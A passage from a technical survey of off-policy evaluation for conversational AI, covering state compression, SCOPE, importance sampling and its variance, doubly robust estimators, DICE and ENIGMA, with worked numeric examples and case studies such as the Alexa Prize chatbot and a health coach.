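Suppose the logging policy had also closed 10% of the unsolved cases by mistake. Separate vectors would give the correct estimate, 0.5. With the merged vector, closings with a score of 1 would make up 50% of all cases and closings with a score of 0 would make up 5%, so the average score for a closing would be about 0.91.

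Fine-tuning the encoder to predict rewards might not solve the original problem. Since every logged closing earned 1, the encoder could predict those rewards perfectly without distinguishing the two situations. It would have to distinguish them to predict when the logging policy closes. Hao and colleagues build this requirement into a second kind of compression, in which two states can share a vector only if the logging policy acted the same way in both. This is also a good reason to train embeddings on the treatment as well as the outcome, as *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* does.

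### Information missing from the transcript

An encoder cannot recover information that is missing from the transcript. For example, a human agent might close a conversation because the customer's account shows a successful payment, or because the customer sounds relieved on the phone. Researchers call such settings partially observable.

Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, give the example of a doctor who tends to prescribe an expensive drug to wealthier patients. Wealthier patients also tend to recover better, whatever they take, so if the records omit wealth, the drug appears more effective than it is. The paper shows that this bias can be arbitrarily large. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) finds that treating the observation as the full state biases both reweighting and value-based estimates.

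This is less of a problem when a language model produced the logs and the developers saved everything it read, including its instructions and any tool results. A user's unstated impatience still affects the outcome, but it can influence the model's choices only through what the user writes. The full record is then sufficient in principle, though a vector computed from it may omit necessary information.

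Tennenholtz and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which treats the observations before and after a decision as two noisy views of the hidden state and calculates the target policy's value from them. The method requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and the observations must carry enough information about those states. It also inverts matrices of estimated probabilities, which can require a very large sample. Using it on conversations would probably mean sorting messages into a few categories first.

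### SCOPE

*Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents SCOPE, a method that works almost entirely with embeddings. It chooses a chatbot's replies by simulating how the conversation might continue, using vectors instead of written messages.

The encoder is a frozen copy of Llama Guard 2, a model from Meta that detects harmful content. Its second-last layer represents a conversation as 4,096 numbers, which the researchers call its position in semantic space. If $f$ is the encoder, the action is the change in position when reply $a$ is added to history $s$:

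$$\tilde a = f(s + a) - f(s) .$$

The learned transition model has two parts. One predicts which replies a chatbot might give from a position, and the other predicts the position after the user responds. Both were trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Since users can respond to the same reply in different ways, the model has to produce a range of outcomes. One version uses four separately trained networks for each part, and another predicts a mixture of 256 Gaussian distributions.

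A reward model $F_R$ estimates the score of the whole conversation up to a given position. The reward for a turn is the difference between successive scores:

$$\tilde R = F_R(\tilde s') - F_R(\tilde s) ,$$

where $\tilde s$ and $\tilde s'$ are the positions before and after the turn. If the score is the total length of the user's messages, and this grows from 40 to 65 tokens, the turn earns 25. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one.

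At each turn, a language model proposes five replies. SCOPE simulates many continuations of each and picks the reply with the highest estimated return.

In the SCOPE paper, Chen and colleagues prove that planning with vectors selects the same reply as planning with text if every conversation has its own unique vector and the learned transitions and rewards are exact. They accept that these assumptions may be impossible to meet in practice. Unique vectors would rule out merged states entirely, which is more than Hao and colleagues require.

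The evaluation of SCOPE used 200 conversation openings, with another language model playing the user for five turns. The two goals were to make the user write more, as a stand-in for engagement, and to avoid harmful content. On everyday openings from the DailyDialog dataset, SCOPE with three seconds of planning per turn made the user's messages 148 tokens longer in total than choosing replies at random did. A method that used a language model to look one turn ahead added 37 tokens. On harmfulness, SCOPE improved the score by 41 points over random choice, compared with 18 for picking the reply that looked safest.

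SCOPE was also much faster than the same kind of search when a language model wrote out the simulated messages. One simulated continuation took 0.18 seconds instead of 16.63 seconds. With one second of planning, SCOPE earned more reward than the slower search did with 70 seconds.

Training the mixture version also showed that a nearly correct vector can still give the wrong reward. The predicted positions were good, but the harmfulness scores calculated from them were often wrong, even though the embedding came from a model built to detect harm and the score is a linear function of it. Adding a term to the training loss for errors in the score fixed this.

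SCOPE's success as a planner does not show that it can estimate policy value accurately, because a planner only has to pick the best of five replies. Chen and colleagues also found that more accurate predictions of the next position did not reliably lead to better planning. Because a language model played the user, the results are weak evidence of how well the learned transitions match conversations with real people.

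### A student described by 25 numbers

*Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) uses a far smaller state that a person can read. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet write 3,000 conversations between a tutor and an easily distracted sixth-grade student, all about the same average-speed problem. After each student message, Claude answered a list of questions, such as whether the student was frustrated, had gone off topic or had written down an equation. These answers, some running counts and the outputs of two classifiers made up the state, a vector of 25 numbers. Claude also labelled each tutor message as one of four moves: instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question.

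One of the questions Claude answers is whether the student has solved the problem. If it answers correctly, this state would distinguish the two situations in the closing example. The counts, such as how many questions the tutor has asked, keep some information from earlier turns.

The researchers used these logs to train policies that choose the tutor's next move, with a reward of 1 if the student solved the problem within 20 turns and −1 otherwise. Another copy of Claude then wrote the tutor's words. The researchers tested each policy in 300 new conversations with a simulated student. Policies trained by reinforcement learning led to more correct solutions than a tutor that only followed a prompt. The best policy used conservative Q-learning, a method that avoids relying on moves with little support in the logs. Its training data included 2,500 extra conversations in which the tutor tried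 promising moves.

However, the compression may have lost important information. Nam and colleagues trained one policy to copy the original tutor's most common move in each state. It did worse than the prompted tutor, although a prompted model had written its training conversations. They suspect that histories that needed different moves were reduced to the same 25 numbers. They also point out that the copy always made the same move in a given state, while the prompted tutor could vary its moves, so lost information may not explain the whole difference.

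The best policy did not transfer well to seven new maths problems, where its average success rate was about 27%, almost the same as the prompted tutor's. None of the 25 numbers encodes which problem the student is working on. Nam and colleagues suggest that the same state and move may lead to different next states on different problems, which would violate the second half of the model-irrelevance condition. Alternatively, training on a single problem may have covered too few situations.

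### Choosing an encoder

Recent tests suggest that an encoder's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it handles long conversations. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LMEB*, tested 30 encoders on finding relevant information in different kinds of stored memory. In the conversation category, the encoder had to find the turn or session that answered a question. This was the weakest category for 24 of the 30, and the best score was 59.6 out of 100.

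Larger encoders were not reliably better. Among three versions of Qwen3-Embedding, the one with 0.6 billion parameters scored 51.0 on conversations, the 4-billion version 43.6 and the 8-billion version 51.7. Encoders' scores on a standard retrieval benchmark also did little to predict their conversation scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.14, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

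Zhao and colleagues also tried rerankers, which reorder an encoder's best matches. On conversations, the best reranker raised one encoder's score from 50.8 to 66.4. Rerankers usually process the question and each candidate together, so much of the missing information was probably in the text but hard to recover by comparing separate vectors.

The benchmark tests how well an encoder finds one relevant turn, not how well a single vector represents a whole conversation or predicts rewards. It also compares complete encoders, so it does not help with choosing a layer within one. A more direct test would be to predict the reward, the user's next reaction and the logging policy's next action from the vector, and again from the full transcript. If the transcript gives clearly better predictions on new conversations, the vector probably lacks information needed for the estimate.

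## Can logged conversations be reweighted to stand for a new policy?

In the support-assistant example, the logging policy asked a clarifying question in 80 of 100 conversations, while the target policy would ask one in 20. We found the target policy's value, 0.82, by reweighting the scores to match the target policy's proportions. Importance sampling applies this reweighting to each conversation separately. It multiplies each logged return by a weight, which is large when the target policy is more likely than the logging policy to produce that conversation.

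### Why the user cancels out

The probability that the target policy produces a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) .$$

The terms written with $P$, which describe the users, are unknown, but they appear unchanged in $p_\mu(\tau)$. Dividing one probability by the other removes them:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

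This is the importance weight. Calculating it requires no model of the user, only the probability that each policy gave to each logged reply. The weighted returns have the right average because

$$V(\pi) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\mu(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau)\,] .$$

The middle step needs coverage, since a conversation that the logging policy could never produce has no weight. With $n$ logged conversations, the estimator is

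$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i .$$

It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs is exactly $V(\pi)$.

In the example, a conversation with a clarifying question has a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and one with an immediate answer has a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The estimate is

$$\frac{80 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 4 \times 0.9}{100} = 0.82 .$$

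The 20 immediate answers now carry 80% of the total weight, so the log is less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with older data, defines as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all weights are equal and 1 if one conversation has all the weight. Here it is $100^2/(80 \times 0.0625 + 20 \times 16)$, or about 31. The estimate is roughly as precise as an average over 31 conversations held by the target policy, provided that the weights are not strongly related to the returns and that we divide by the sum of the weights, as explained below.

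### Longer conversations

Now suppose each conversation contains five such choices, all independent. Its weight is the product of five factors, each 0.25 or 4. The average squared weight is $0.8 \times 0.25^2 + 0.2 \times 4^2 = 3.25$ for one choice and $3.25^5$, or about 363, for five. The effective sample size is approximately the number of conversations divided by 363.

| Choices per conversation | Largest possible weight | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 conversations |
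|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.25 | 3,077 |
| 2 | 16 | 10.6 | 947 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 363 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 131,000 | less than 1 |

The same exponential growth occurs in any process whose one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, according to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem across several sciences.

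The calculated effective sample size can also be too high. With five choices, the target policy answers immediately every time in 33% of its conversations. The logging policy does so in one in 3,125 conversations, and each of these has a weight of 1,024. A log of 1,000 conversations has a 73% chance of containing none of them. The effective sample size calculated from a log without any would typically be about 17, when it should be about 3. The average weight gives a better warning, since it would be around 0.67 instead of 1.

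In real logs, a few trajectories can carry most of the weight. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) calculated weights for treatment policies on 500 patient trajectories. For an unmodified language model, the effective sample size was 2.1, and one patient carried about 63% of the total weight, even after the researchers had capped the ratio for each step at 20, which affected 89% of the steps.

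But if the target policy differs from the logging policy at only one of the five choices, the other four factors are 1, and 10,000 conversations are again worth about 3,077. Reweighting is therefore much better suited to testing a small change than a new system.

### Reducing the variance

**Per-turn weights.** A reply cannot affect a reward that arrived before it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that weights each reward using only the replies up to that point:

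$$\hat V_{\text{turn}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \gamma^{\,t-1}\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_{i,k}\Bigr) r_{i,t}, \qquad \rho_{i,k} = \frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\mu(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})} .$$

This is still unbiased because the ratios it leaves out average 1, whatever happened earlier. It usually has less variance. In the example, the average squared weight on a first-turn reward falls from 363 to 3.25. But if the only reward comes at the end of the conversation, as in the set-up used by Jiang, Dai and colleagues, the formula is identical to the original.

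A more drastic shortcut uses only the current turn's ratio, $\rho_{i,t}$. This keeps the weights small but does not account for how the conversation reached that point, so it estimates the same quantity as next-reply scoring, not the policy value.

**Self-normalised weights.** Plain importance sampling can give impossible answers. Suppose the log of 100 one-choice conversations happened to contain 26 immediate answers instead of 20, with the same mean scores. The estimate would be 1.03, although no score can exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ gives

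$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i} ,$$

which is 0.84 for this log. A self-normalised estimate always lies between the lowest and highest observed returns.

This version is biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows. With a single conversation, the weight divided by itself is 1, so the estimate is that conversation's return, which on average is the value of the logging policy. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) explain in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that more data moves the expected estimate from the logging policy's value towards the target policy's. With a small log, the estimate for a new policy therefore tends to be too close to the logging policy's value.

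The bias is often worth accepting. If each of the 100 conversations succeeds or fails, with success rates of 0.5 after a question and 0.9 after an immediate answer, the standard error is about 0.15 for plain importance sampling and 0.06 for the self-normalised version. Running the target policy live for 100 conversations would give 0.04.

**Clipping** replaces every weight above a threshold $c$ with $c$. In the original log of 100 conversations, a threshold of 2 raises the effective sample size from 31 to 42 but lowers the estimate from 0.82 to 0.46. Self-normalising the clipped weights gives 0.77, which is closer to 0.82 but still biased towards the logging policy's 0.58.

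Agarwal and Kakade note that clipping introduces bias only where a weight exceeds the threshold, so the probability of exceeding it indicates how large the bias could be. This probability is calculated under the target policy. In the example, clipping affects 20% of the logged conversations but 80% of those the target policy would hold.

**Doubly robust estimates.** A model's predictions can also reduce the variance. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the model's prediction of the target policy's future return after reply $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat V(s)$ be the average of these predictions over the replies the target policy might give. For a single turn, the doubly robust estimate from one conversation is

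$$\hat V(s) + \rho\,\bigl(r - \hat Q(s,a)\bigr) .$$

The first term is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the observed error. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for questions and 0.7 for immediate answers, when the logged means are 0.5 and 0.9. Its prediction for the target policy is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.68$. The average correction is

$$\frac{80 \times 0.25 \times (-0.1) + 20 \times 4 \times 0.2}{100} = 0.14 ,$$

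which brings the estimate to 0.82. On the log with 26 immediate answers, the same mediocre model gives 0.87, compared with 1.03 for plain importance sampling. The weights now multiply prediction errors, which are smaller than the scores themselves. The predictions can also come from a referee, whose errors the same formula can correct.

Jiang and Li extend this to longer conversations by working backwards from the last turn. Starting from $\hat V_{T+1} = 0$, they calculate

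$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\,\bigl(r_t + \gamma\,\hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

for each turn. The value at the first turn is the estimate from that conversation, and the final estimate averages these over the log. Setting every prediction to zero gives back the per-turn version.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. To keep it unbiased, developers must not train the model on the conversations it helps to evaluate. They can split the log in two, fit a model on each half, apply each model to the other half and average the results.

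In Jiang and Li's tests on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, the doubly robust estimator had lower error than either plain or self-normalised weights for all four target policies. In a sailing simulation, self-normalised weights matched it for two of the four. Thomas and Brunskill self-normalise the doubly robust estimator and also blend it with purely model-based predictions to minimise the expected squared error.

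Even perfect predictions leave much of the variance. In the success-or-failure example, knowing the rates of 0.5 and 0.9 exactly would reduce the standard error only to about 0.055, hardly better than self-normalising. No model can predict which individual users will succeed, and the weights multiply that uncertainty.

Jiang and Li prove that this is unavoidable in a setting much like dialogue, where the state is the whole history and the only reward comes at the end. The variance of any unbiased estimator, for a single conversation, is at least

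$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho_k\Bigr)^{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(V(s_t)\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}\bigr)\Bigr] ,$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the true expected return from that point. The variance term measures how much the user's next message changes the prospects of success. If users can still surprise the system late in a long conversation, the bound contains a squared product of many ratios. Getting below it requires an additional assumption, for example that different histories can share a state, or some bias.

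### Tokens and dialogue moves

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, so the probability of the reply is itself a product:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} \pi(y_j \mid s, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) ,$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are its tokens. For importance sampling, a 200-token reply is 200 choices. Suppose the two models are so similar that each token raises the average squared weight by only 1%. One reply then raises it by a factor of $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3, and five replies by a factor of about 21,000. A log of 10,000 conversations would have an effective sample size below 1.

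*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives this multiplication of variances for language-model training, assuming the ratios are independent. The ratios for real tokens vary much more, and *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) warns that a few tokens to which the logging policy gave a low probability can have ratios many orders of magnitude above one. Liu and colleagues measured likelihood ratios spanning roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude for whole trajectories of language-model agents.

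Most of this variance has little to do with how the conversation will go. "When are you leaving?" and "What's your departure date?" would usually get the same response, but two models may give them very different probabilities. Some training methods shrink the weight by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is no longer the correct weight, so the estimate becomes biased.

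Decoding settings also affect which replies the logging model could have given. If it always chose its most likely token, every reply but one had a probability of zero in a given context. Sampling only from the most likely tokens also rules out some replies, even though the model's raw probabilities for them are positive.

A policy that chooses among a few dialogue moves avoids most of these problems. Suppose it picks a move $m$, such as "ask a question", and a separate language model $g$ then writes the words. If both policies use the same writer, its probabilities cancel just as the user's do:

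$$\frac{\pi(m \mid s)\,g(a \mid s,m)}{\mu(m \mid s)\,g(a \mid s,m)} = \frac{\pi(m \mid s)}{\mu(m \mid s)} .$$

Each turn now contributes one ratio instead of hundreds. If the logging policy chooses uniformly among four moves, no ratio can exceed 4. If the new policy also uses a new writer, the cancellation fails and the weights don't account for the change in wording.

Even with only a few moves to choose from, the variance grows exponentially with the number of turns. If the target policy always makes one particular move in each state and the logging policy chooses uniformly among four, 10,000 five-turn conversations have an effective sample size of about 10.

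### The Alexa Prize chatbot

Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) reported an early test with real users in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*. They built a system for Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for chatbots that could hold spoken conversations on popular topics. The system had 22 response models that could each propose a reply, and the policy chose one of the proposed replies.

Users could rate a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. The researchers used 4,340 rated dialogues to build a reward model that predicted this final score at every turn from 23 features, including the length of the reply, the sentiment of the user's last message and signs of confusion. On held-out dialogues, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with users' scores. Its mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average. The researchers attributed the weak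 predictions to the small amount of data and the many other influences on a score, such as speech recognition errors and the user's mood.

For off-policy evaluation, they divided each conversation's score equally among its turns and set a turn's reward to zero if the user's next message was negative. They considered the full product of ratios too variable, so they truncated each weight to the current turn's ratio. They used the same formula with a reward of 1 per turn to estimate how long conversations would last.

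The table compares these estimates with users' scores in the first live test, which randomly assigned users to policies and collected about 200 ratings for each policy.

| What the policy learned from | Offline score | Offline number of turns | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted user scores | 2.45 | 10.08 | 2.86 |
| Simulated conversations | 2.08 | 8.28 | 3.15 |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 2.06 | 8.19 | 2.80 |
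| Reweighted learned rewards | 1.29 | 5.02 | 2.84 |
| Learned rewards alone | 0.94 | 3.66 | 2.74 |

The rank correlation between the offline and live scores is 0.8, but it covers only five policies, and four of the live scores lie within 0.12 of each other, with margins of error around 0.2. The only clear winner was the policy trained in simulation. A simple hand-written rule scored 2.86, as high as the policy that the offline estimates ranked first.

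A more basic problem is that the offline scores rank the policies almost entirely by estimated conversation length. Dividing each score by the estimated number of turns gives between 0.24 and 0.26 for every policy. Yet truncated weights cannot show that one policy leads to longer conversations than another. If the logs cover a policy, its one-turn weights average 1 at every point, so its estimated number of turns should match the average in the logs. The spread from 3.66 to 10.08 must come from chance, gaps in coverage or incorrect logging probabilities. Self-normalising would have removed most of it.

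Serban and colleagues advise taking the top policy's lead "with a grain of salt", because they had trained that policy to maximise the same biased estimate. They tested it against the simulation-trained policy twice more. It scored 3.06 against 2.92 in the second test and 3.03 against 3.06 in the third, and neither difference was statistically significant. They suggest the users had changed, with fewer children on holiday and more people who had already tried rival chatbots. If so, even with a perfect estimate from the old logs, they might have picked the wrong policy for the new users.

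### The health coach

Ozolcer and Bae's health-coaching study is a much smaller but more recent example. Seven students had 350 turns of conversation with a language-model coach and rated 280 of them. The researchers kept the language model fixed and evaluated only the coach's choices of tool and style.

The system had not recorded the probabilities of these choices, so the researchers estimated them by training two classifiers, one for the tool and one for the style. Both classifiers used the conversation and facts about the user. Each turn's weight is the product of a tool ratio and a style ratio, which assumes that the two choices were independent given this information.

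The style probabilities were fairly accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.05, but the error for the tool probabilities was 0.16. Such errors can change the weights considerably. If the true probability of a choice was 0.20 and the classifier estimated 0.36, a policy that always makes this choice would get a weight of 2.8 instead of 5.

The researchers clipped weights at 50 and report that this affected at most 0.29% of turns, or about one in 350. Even so few turns can still matter, because if the weights average about 1, a single turn with a weight of 50 carries about a seventh of the total weight of 350 turns.

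The researchers used self-normalised weights for an objective reward, based mainly on whether tools worked, and a doubly robust estimator for satisfaction. Users had rated only 80% of turns, so the satisfaction estimator also corrected for how likely each turn was to get a rating. They then combined the rewards, giving satisfaction more weight for users with low health literacy and tool success more weight for the others.

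A policy that always used a tool had the highest combined value, at 0.30 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52), compared with 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.20) for never using one, but the intervals overlapped. The lead also depended on the weighting, because always using a tool did slightly worse on both the objective reward and satisfaction when the researchers reported them separately.

The estimated effects differed greatly between users. For those with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered the estimated objective reward by 0.32 and satisfaction by 1.44 standardised units, compared with never using one. For those with high literacy and low confidence, always using a tool raised the reward by 0.60 and satisfaction by 0.53. With only seven people in four groups, at least one group had a single member, so these figures may describe individuals more than types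 of user. Still, a developer who looked only at the combined average would not have seen that the policy might harm some users.

These estimates are per turn, so the figure for always using a tool applies to using one at each point in the logged conversations, not to a whole conversation conducted that way. After turn 15, the logged coach used a tool only 26% of the time. The data therefore provide little evidence about how users would feel late in a conversation where every earlier reply had also used a tool.

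## Can the reweighting be learned without knowing the logging policy?

Importance sampling needs the probability that the logging policy gave to each reply, and developers often don't have it. Ozolcer and Bae had to reconstruct these probabilities with classifiers. If human staff wrote the replies, the records contain no such probabilities. Xiang and colleagues point out that likelihoods are also often unavailable for language models that developers can use only through an API. DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods instead learn the weights from the logged conversations.

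### The density ratio

DICE methods weight each logged turn by a density ratio,

$$\zeta(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)} .$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the fraction of turns in which the target policy would be in state $s$ and give reply $a$, and $d^D(s,a)$ is the same fraction in the log. If the ratio $\zeta(s,a)$ is 2, the combination would be twice as common under the target policy as it is in the log. The average of $\zeta(s,a)\,r$ over the logged turns is the target policy's average reward per turn.

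Suppose 100 logged conversations with the support assistant have two turns each. At the first turn, the assistant asked a clarifying question in 80 conversations and answered at once in 20. Of the 80 users who got a question, 60 then sent a clear message and 20 sent a vague one. Of the 20 who got an answer, 5 sent a clear message and 15 sent a vague one. The log therefore contains 65 clear second messages and 35 vague ones.

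As before, the target policy reverses these first-turn proportions, so each logged question gets a weight of 0.25 and each immediate answer a weight of 4. The number of clear second messages that the target policy would receive is

$$60 \times 0.25 + 5 \times 4 = 35 ,$$

and the number of vague ones is 65. If both policies act alike from then on, a second turn after a clear message has a density ratio of $35/65$, or about 0.54, and one after a vague message has a ratio of $65/35$, or about 1.86. This calculation uses only counts from the log and the target policy's own choices.

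The new weights are also less extreme, because conversations that reach the same state by different routes now share a weight. Importance sampling would still weight the second turns by 0.25 or 4, which gives an effective sample size of 31. With the new weights of 0.54 and 1.86, the effective sample size is about 72.

This gain depends on treating all clear messages alike. If users who first got a wrong answer are harder to please even when they write clearly, merging them with the others biases the estimate. If the state is instead the whole history, only one route leads to each state, so the density ratio equals the importance weight, the product of all the reply ratios so far, and grows just as quickly. In their survey of trajectory ratios, Chen and colleagues caution that density ratios are no "free cure" for poor coverage. The two policies must still overlap in the states they visit,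 and little overlap still produces high variance.

### Learning the ratio from transitions

Counting works only when there are few states and replies. With free text, a model has to predict the ratio. It can't learn from examples of correct ratios, because nobody has seen the target policy's conversations. DICE methods rely instead on a balance condition that the true ratios must satisfy. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, describe it as conservation of flow: the target policy's visits to a state must equal the conversations that start there plus those that arrive from other states. With a discount factor below 1, the condition is

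$$d^\pi(s',a') = \pi(a'\mid s')\Bigl[(1-\gamma)\,p_1(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\Bigr] ,$$

where $p_1(s')$ is the probability that a conversation starts in $s'$, and $d^\pi$ now gives less weight to later turns. The 35 clear messages in the example came from the second part of this equation.

To turn the condition into a training objective, DICE methods introduce a second function, $\nu(s,a)$, which assigns a number to every state and reply. They then solve

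$$\max_{\zeta \ge 0}\;\min_{\nu,\lambda}\;\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_1,a'_1)] + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\zeta(s,a)\,(\gamma\,\nu(s',a') - \nu(s,a))\bigr] + \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_D[\zeta(s,a)]-1\bigr) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[f(\zeta(s,a))\bigr] .$$

The log provides the states $s$, $s'$ and $s_1$ and the reply $a$. The target policy generates the replies $a'$ and $a'_1$. The objective doesn't include the probability of any reply under either policy, so the target policy only needs to generate text.

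The first two terms measure the imbalance between arrivals and visits by adding up $\nu$ over all arrivals and subtracting $\nu$ over all visits. With the true ratios, the result is zero for any $\nu$. If the current ratio for a clear second message is instead 1, the weighted log has 65 visits to that state but only 35 arrivals. When $\nu$ is 1 for clear messages and 0 elsewhere, the sum is $35 - 65 = -30$. Minimising over $\nu$ finds imbalances like this one, and maximising over $\zeta$ removes them, here by lowering the ratio for clear messages.

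The term with $\lambda$ makes the ratios average 1, as they must if both sets of shares add up to 1. The last term, often with $f(x) = x^2$, penalises large ratios and makes the optimisation more stable. *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible functions, this penalty does not bias the weighted average of rewards, whereas a similar penalty on $\nu$ can. In practice, training satisfies the balance condition only approximately, so the penalty may pull the ratios towards 1 and the estimate towards the average reward in the log.

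Nachum and colleagues originally derived their objective from the fact that $\tfrac{1}{2}mx^2 - nx$ is smallest at $x = n/m$. The density ratio is therefore the function $x(s,a)$ that minimises half the average of $x^2$ over the log minus the average of $x$ over the target policy's visits. The second average is unknown, but if $x(s,a)$ is written as $\nu(s,a)$ minus the discounted average of $\nu$ at the next turn, the terms for successive turns cancel and only the starting states remain. This substitution puts an average over possible next messages inside the square, which is hard to estimate because the log records only one continuation of each history. Introducing a second function, $\zeta$, removes the square and creates the minimax problem.

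That derivation works only with discounting. *GenDICE* (2020) also covers the undiscounted case, which suits conversations with a single score at the end. Yang and colleagues later showed that these methods solve the same linear program with different penalties and constraints. *Average-DICE* (2025) learns the ratio by regression and gave stable, accurate estimates in tests on discrete and continuous tasks.

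### How ENIGMA works

ENIGMA, which Jiang and colleagues introduce in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, adapts DICE to conversations with one score at the end.

ENIGMA first adds empty turns to conversations until they all have the same length $T_{\max}$, then joins them end to end, because DICE methods assume a process that never stops. Without the empty turns, the average reward per turn would depend on the lengths of the conversations. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of its conversations, which take five turns each, and fails in the rest, which take ten. Without padding, its reward per turn is $0.8/(0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10)$, or about 0.13. If the failures took only five turns, it would be 0.16, although the success rate is the same. With padding to $T_{\max} = 10$, the reward per turn is 0.08 in both cases, and multiplying by 10 gives the correct value, 0.8.

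Next, the target policy writes one reply at each system turn in every logged conversation. These replies serve only as the $a'$ in the balance condition. Unlike in next-reply scoring, nobody scores them or needs to know how a user would react to them.

ENIGMA then learns $\zeta$ and $\nu$ by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had trained on a large amount of general text. Both functions share the RoBERTa encoder, and each has a small network on top that outputs one number for a history and a reply. ENIGMA squares the output for $\zeta$ so that it can't be negative. Each empty turn has its own adjustable values instead of network outputs. The joined conversations form a continuous loop without discounting, so the separate term for starting states disappears. The constraint on the average is then essential, because setting every ratio to zero would also satisfy the balance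 condition.

Training enforces that constraint only approximately, so the last step divides by the sum of the ratios. If $\zeta_i$ is the ratio for the final reply of conversation $i$ and $r_i$ is its logged score, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i \zeta_i\, r_i}{\sum_i \zeta_i} .$$

Jiang and colleagues tested ENIGMA on two booking agents without this division, and the estimates did not approach the true values. When they removed RoBERTa's pretraining instead, the estimates did approach the true values, but they were less stable and less accurate than with pretraining.

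This is the formula for self-normalised importance sampling, with learned weights. Because ENIGMA's state is the entire history, the exact ratios would be ordinary importance weights and just as extreme. Any reduction in variance has to come from the learned model, which gives similar ratios to conversations it represents similarly. Jiang and colleagues rely on RoBERTa's language pretraining for this.

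### Human scores and referee scores

ENIGMA averages only scores from the logged conversations with people. It has no reward model, and its language model learns only the weights. Its results are therefore evidence about reweighting, but they don't show whether a learned reward model can replace human ratings.

A referee could still supply the scores. ENIGMA's version of the objective contains no rewards, so developers could reuse the same ratios for several referees or quality criteria. They could also learn the ratios from unrated conversations, which are usually far more numerous than rated ones.

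The estimate would then approximate the average score the referee would give the target policy, including the referee's mistakes, which the weights can magnify. Suppose the referee overrates 10% of the logged conversations by 0.5 and scores the rest correctly. Its average error on the log is 0.05. If the target policy would often hold conversations of the overrated kind, they might carry 40% of the weight, and the estimate would be 0.2 too high. Checking the referee on a random sample of the log would therefore greatly underestimate its error on the target policy's conversations.

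### Ticket booking and chit-chat

Jiang and colleagues tested ENIGMA on two groups of chatbots. The first was 24 agents that sold flight tickets, trained on different amounts of data from AirDialog, a collection of about 402,000 conversations between human sellers and customers. Twenty PhD students played customers and talked to every agent five times each, which gave 100 conversations per agent. Each conversation received scores from 0 to 1 for the flight, the final status of the booking and overall success.

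The second group consisted of 29 chit-chat agents from an earlier study, trained on the ConvAI2 dataset. The log had 2,616 conversations, about 90 per agent, with human ratings on ten measures such as fluency, enjoyment and how well the bot listened.

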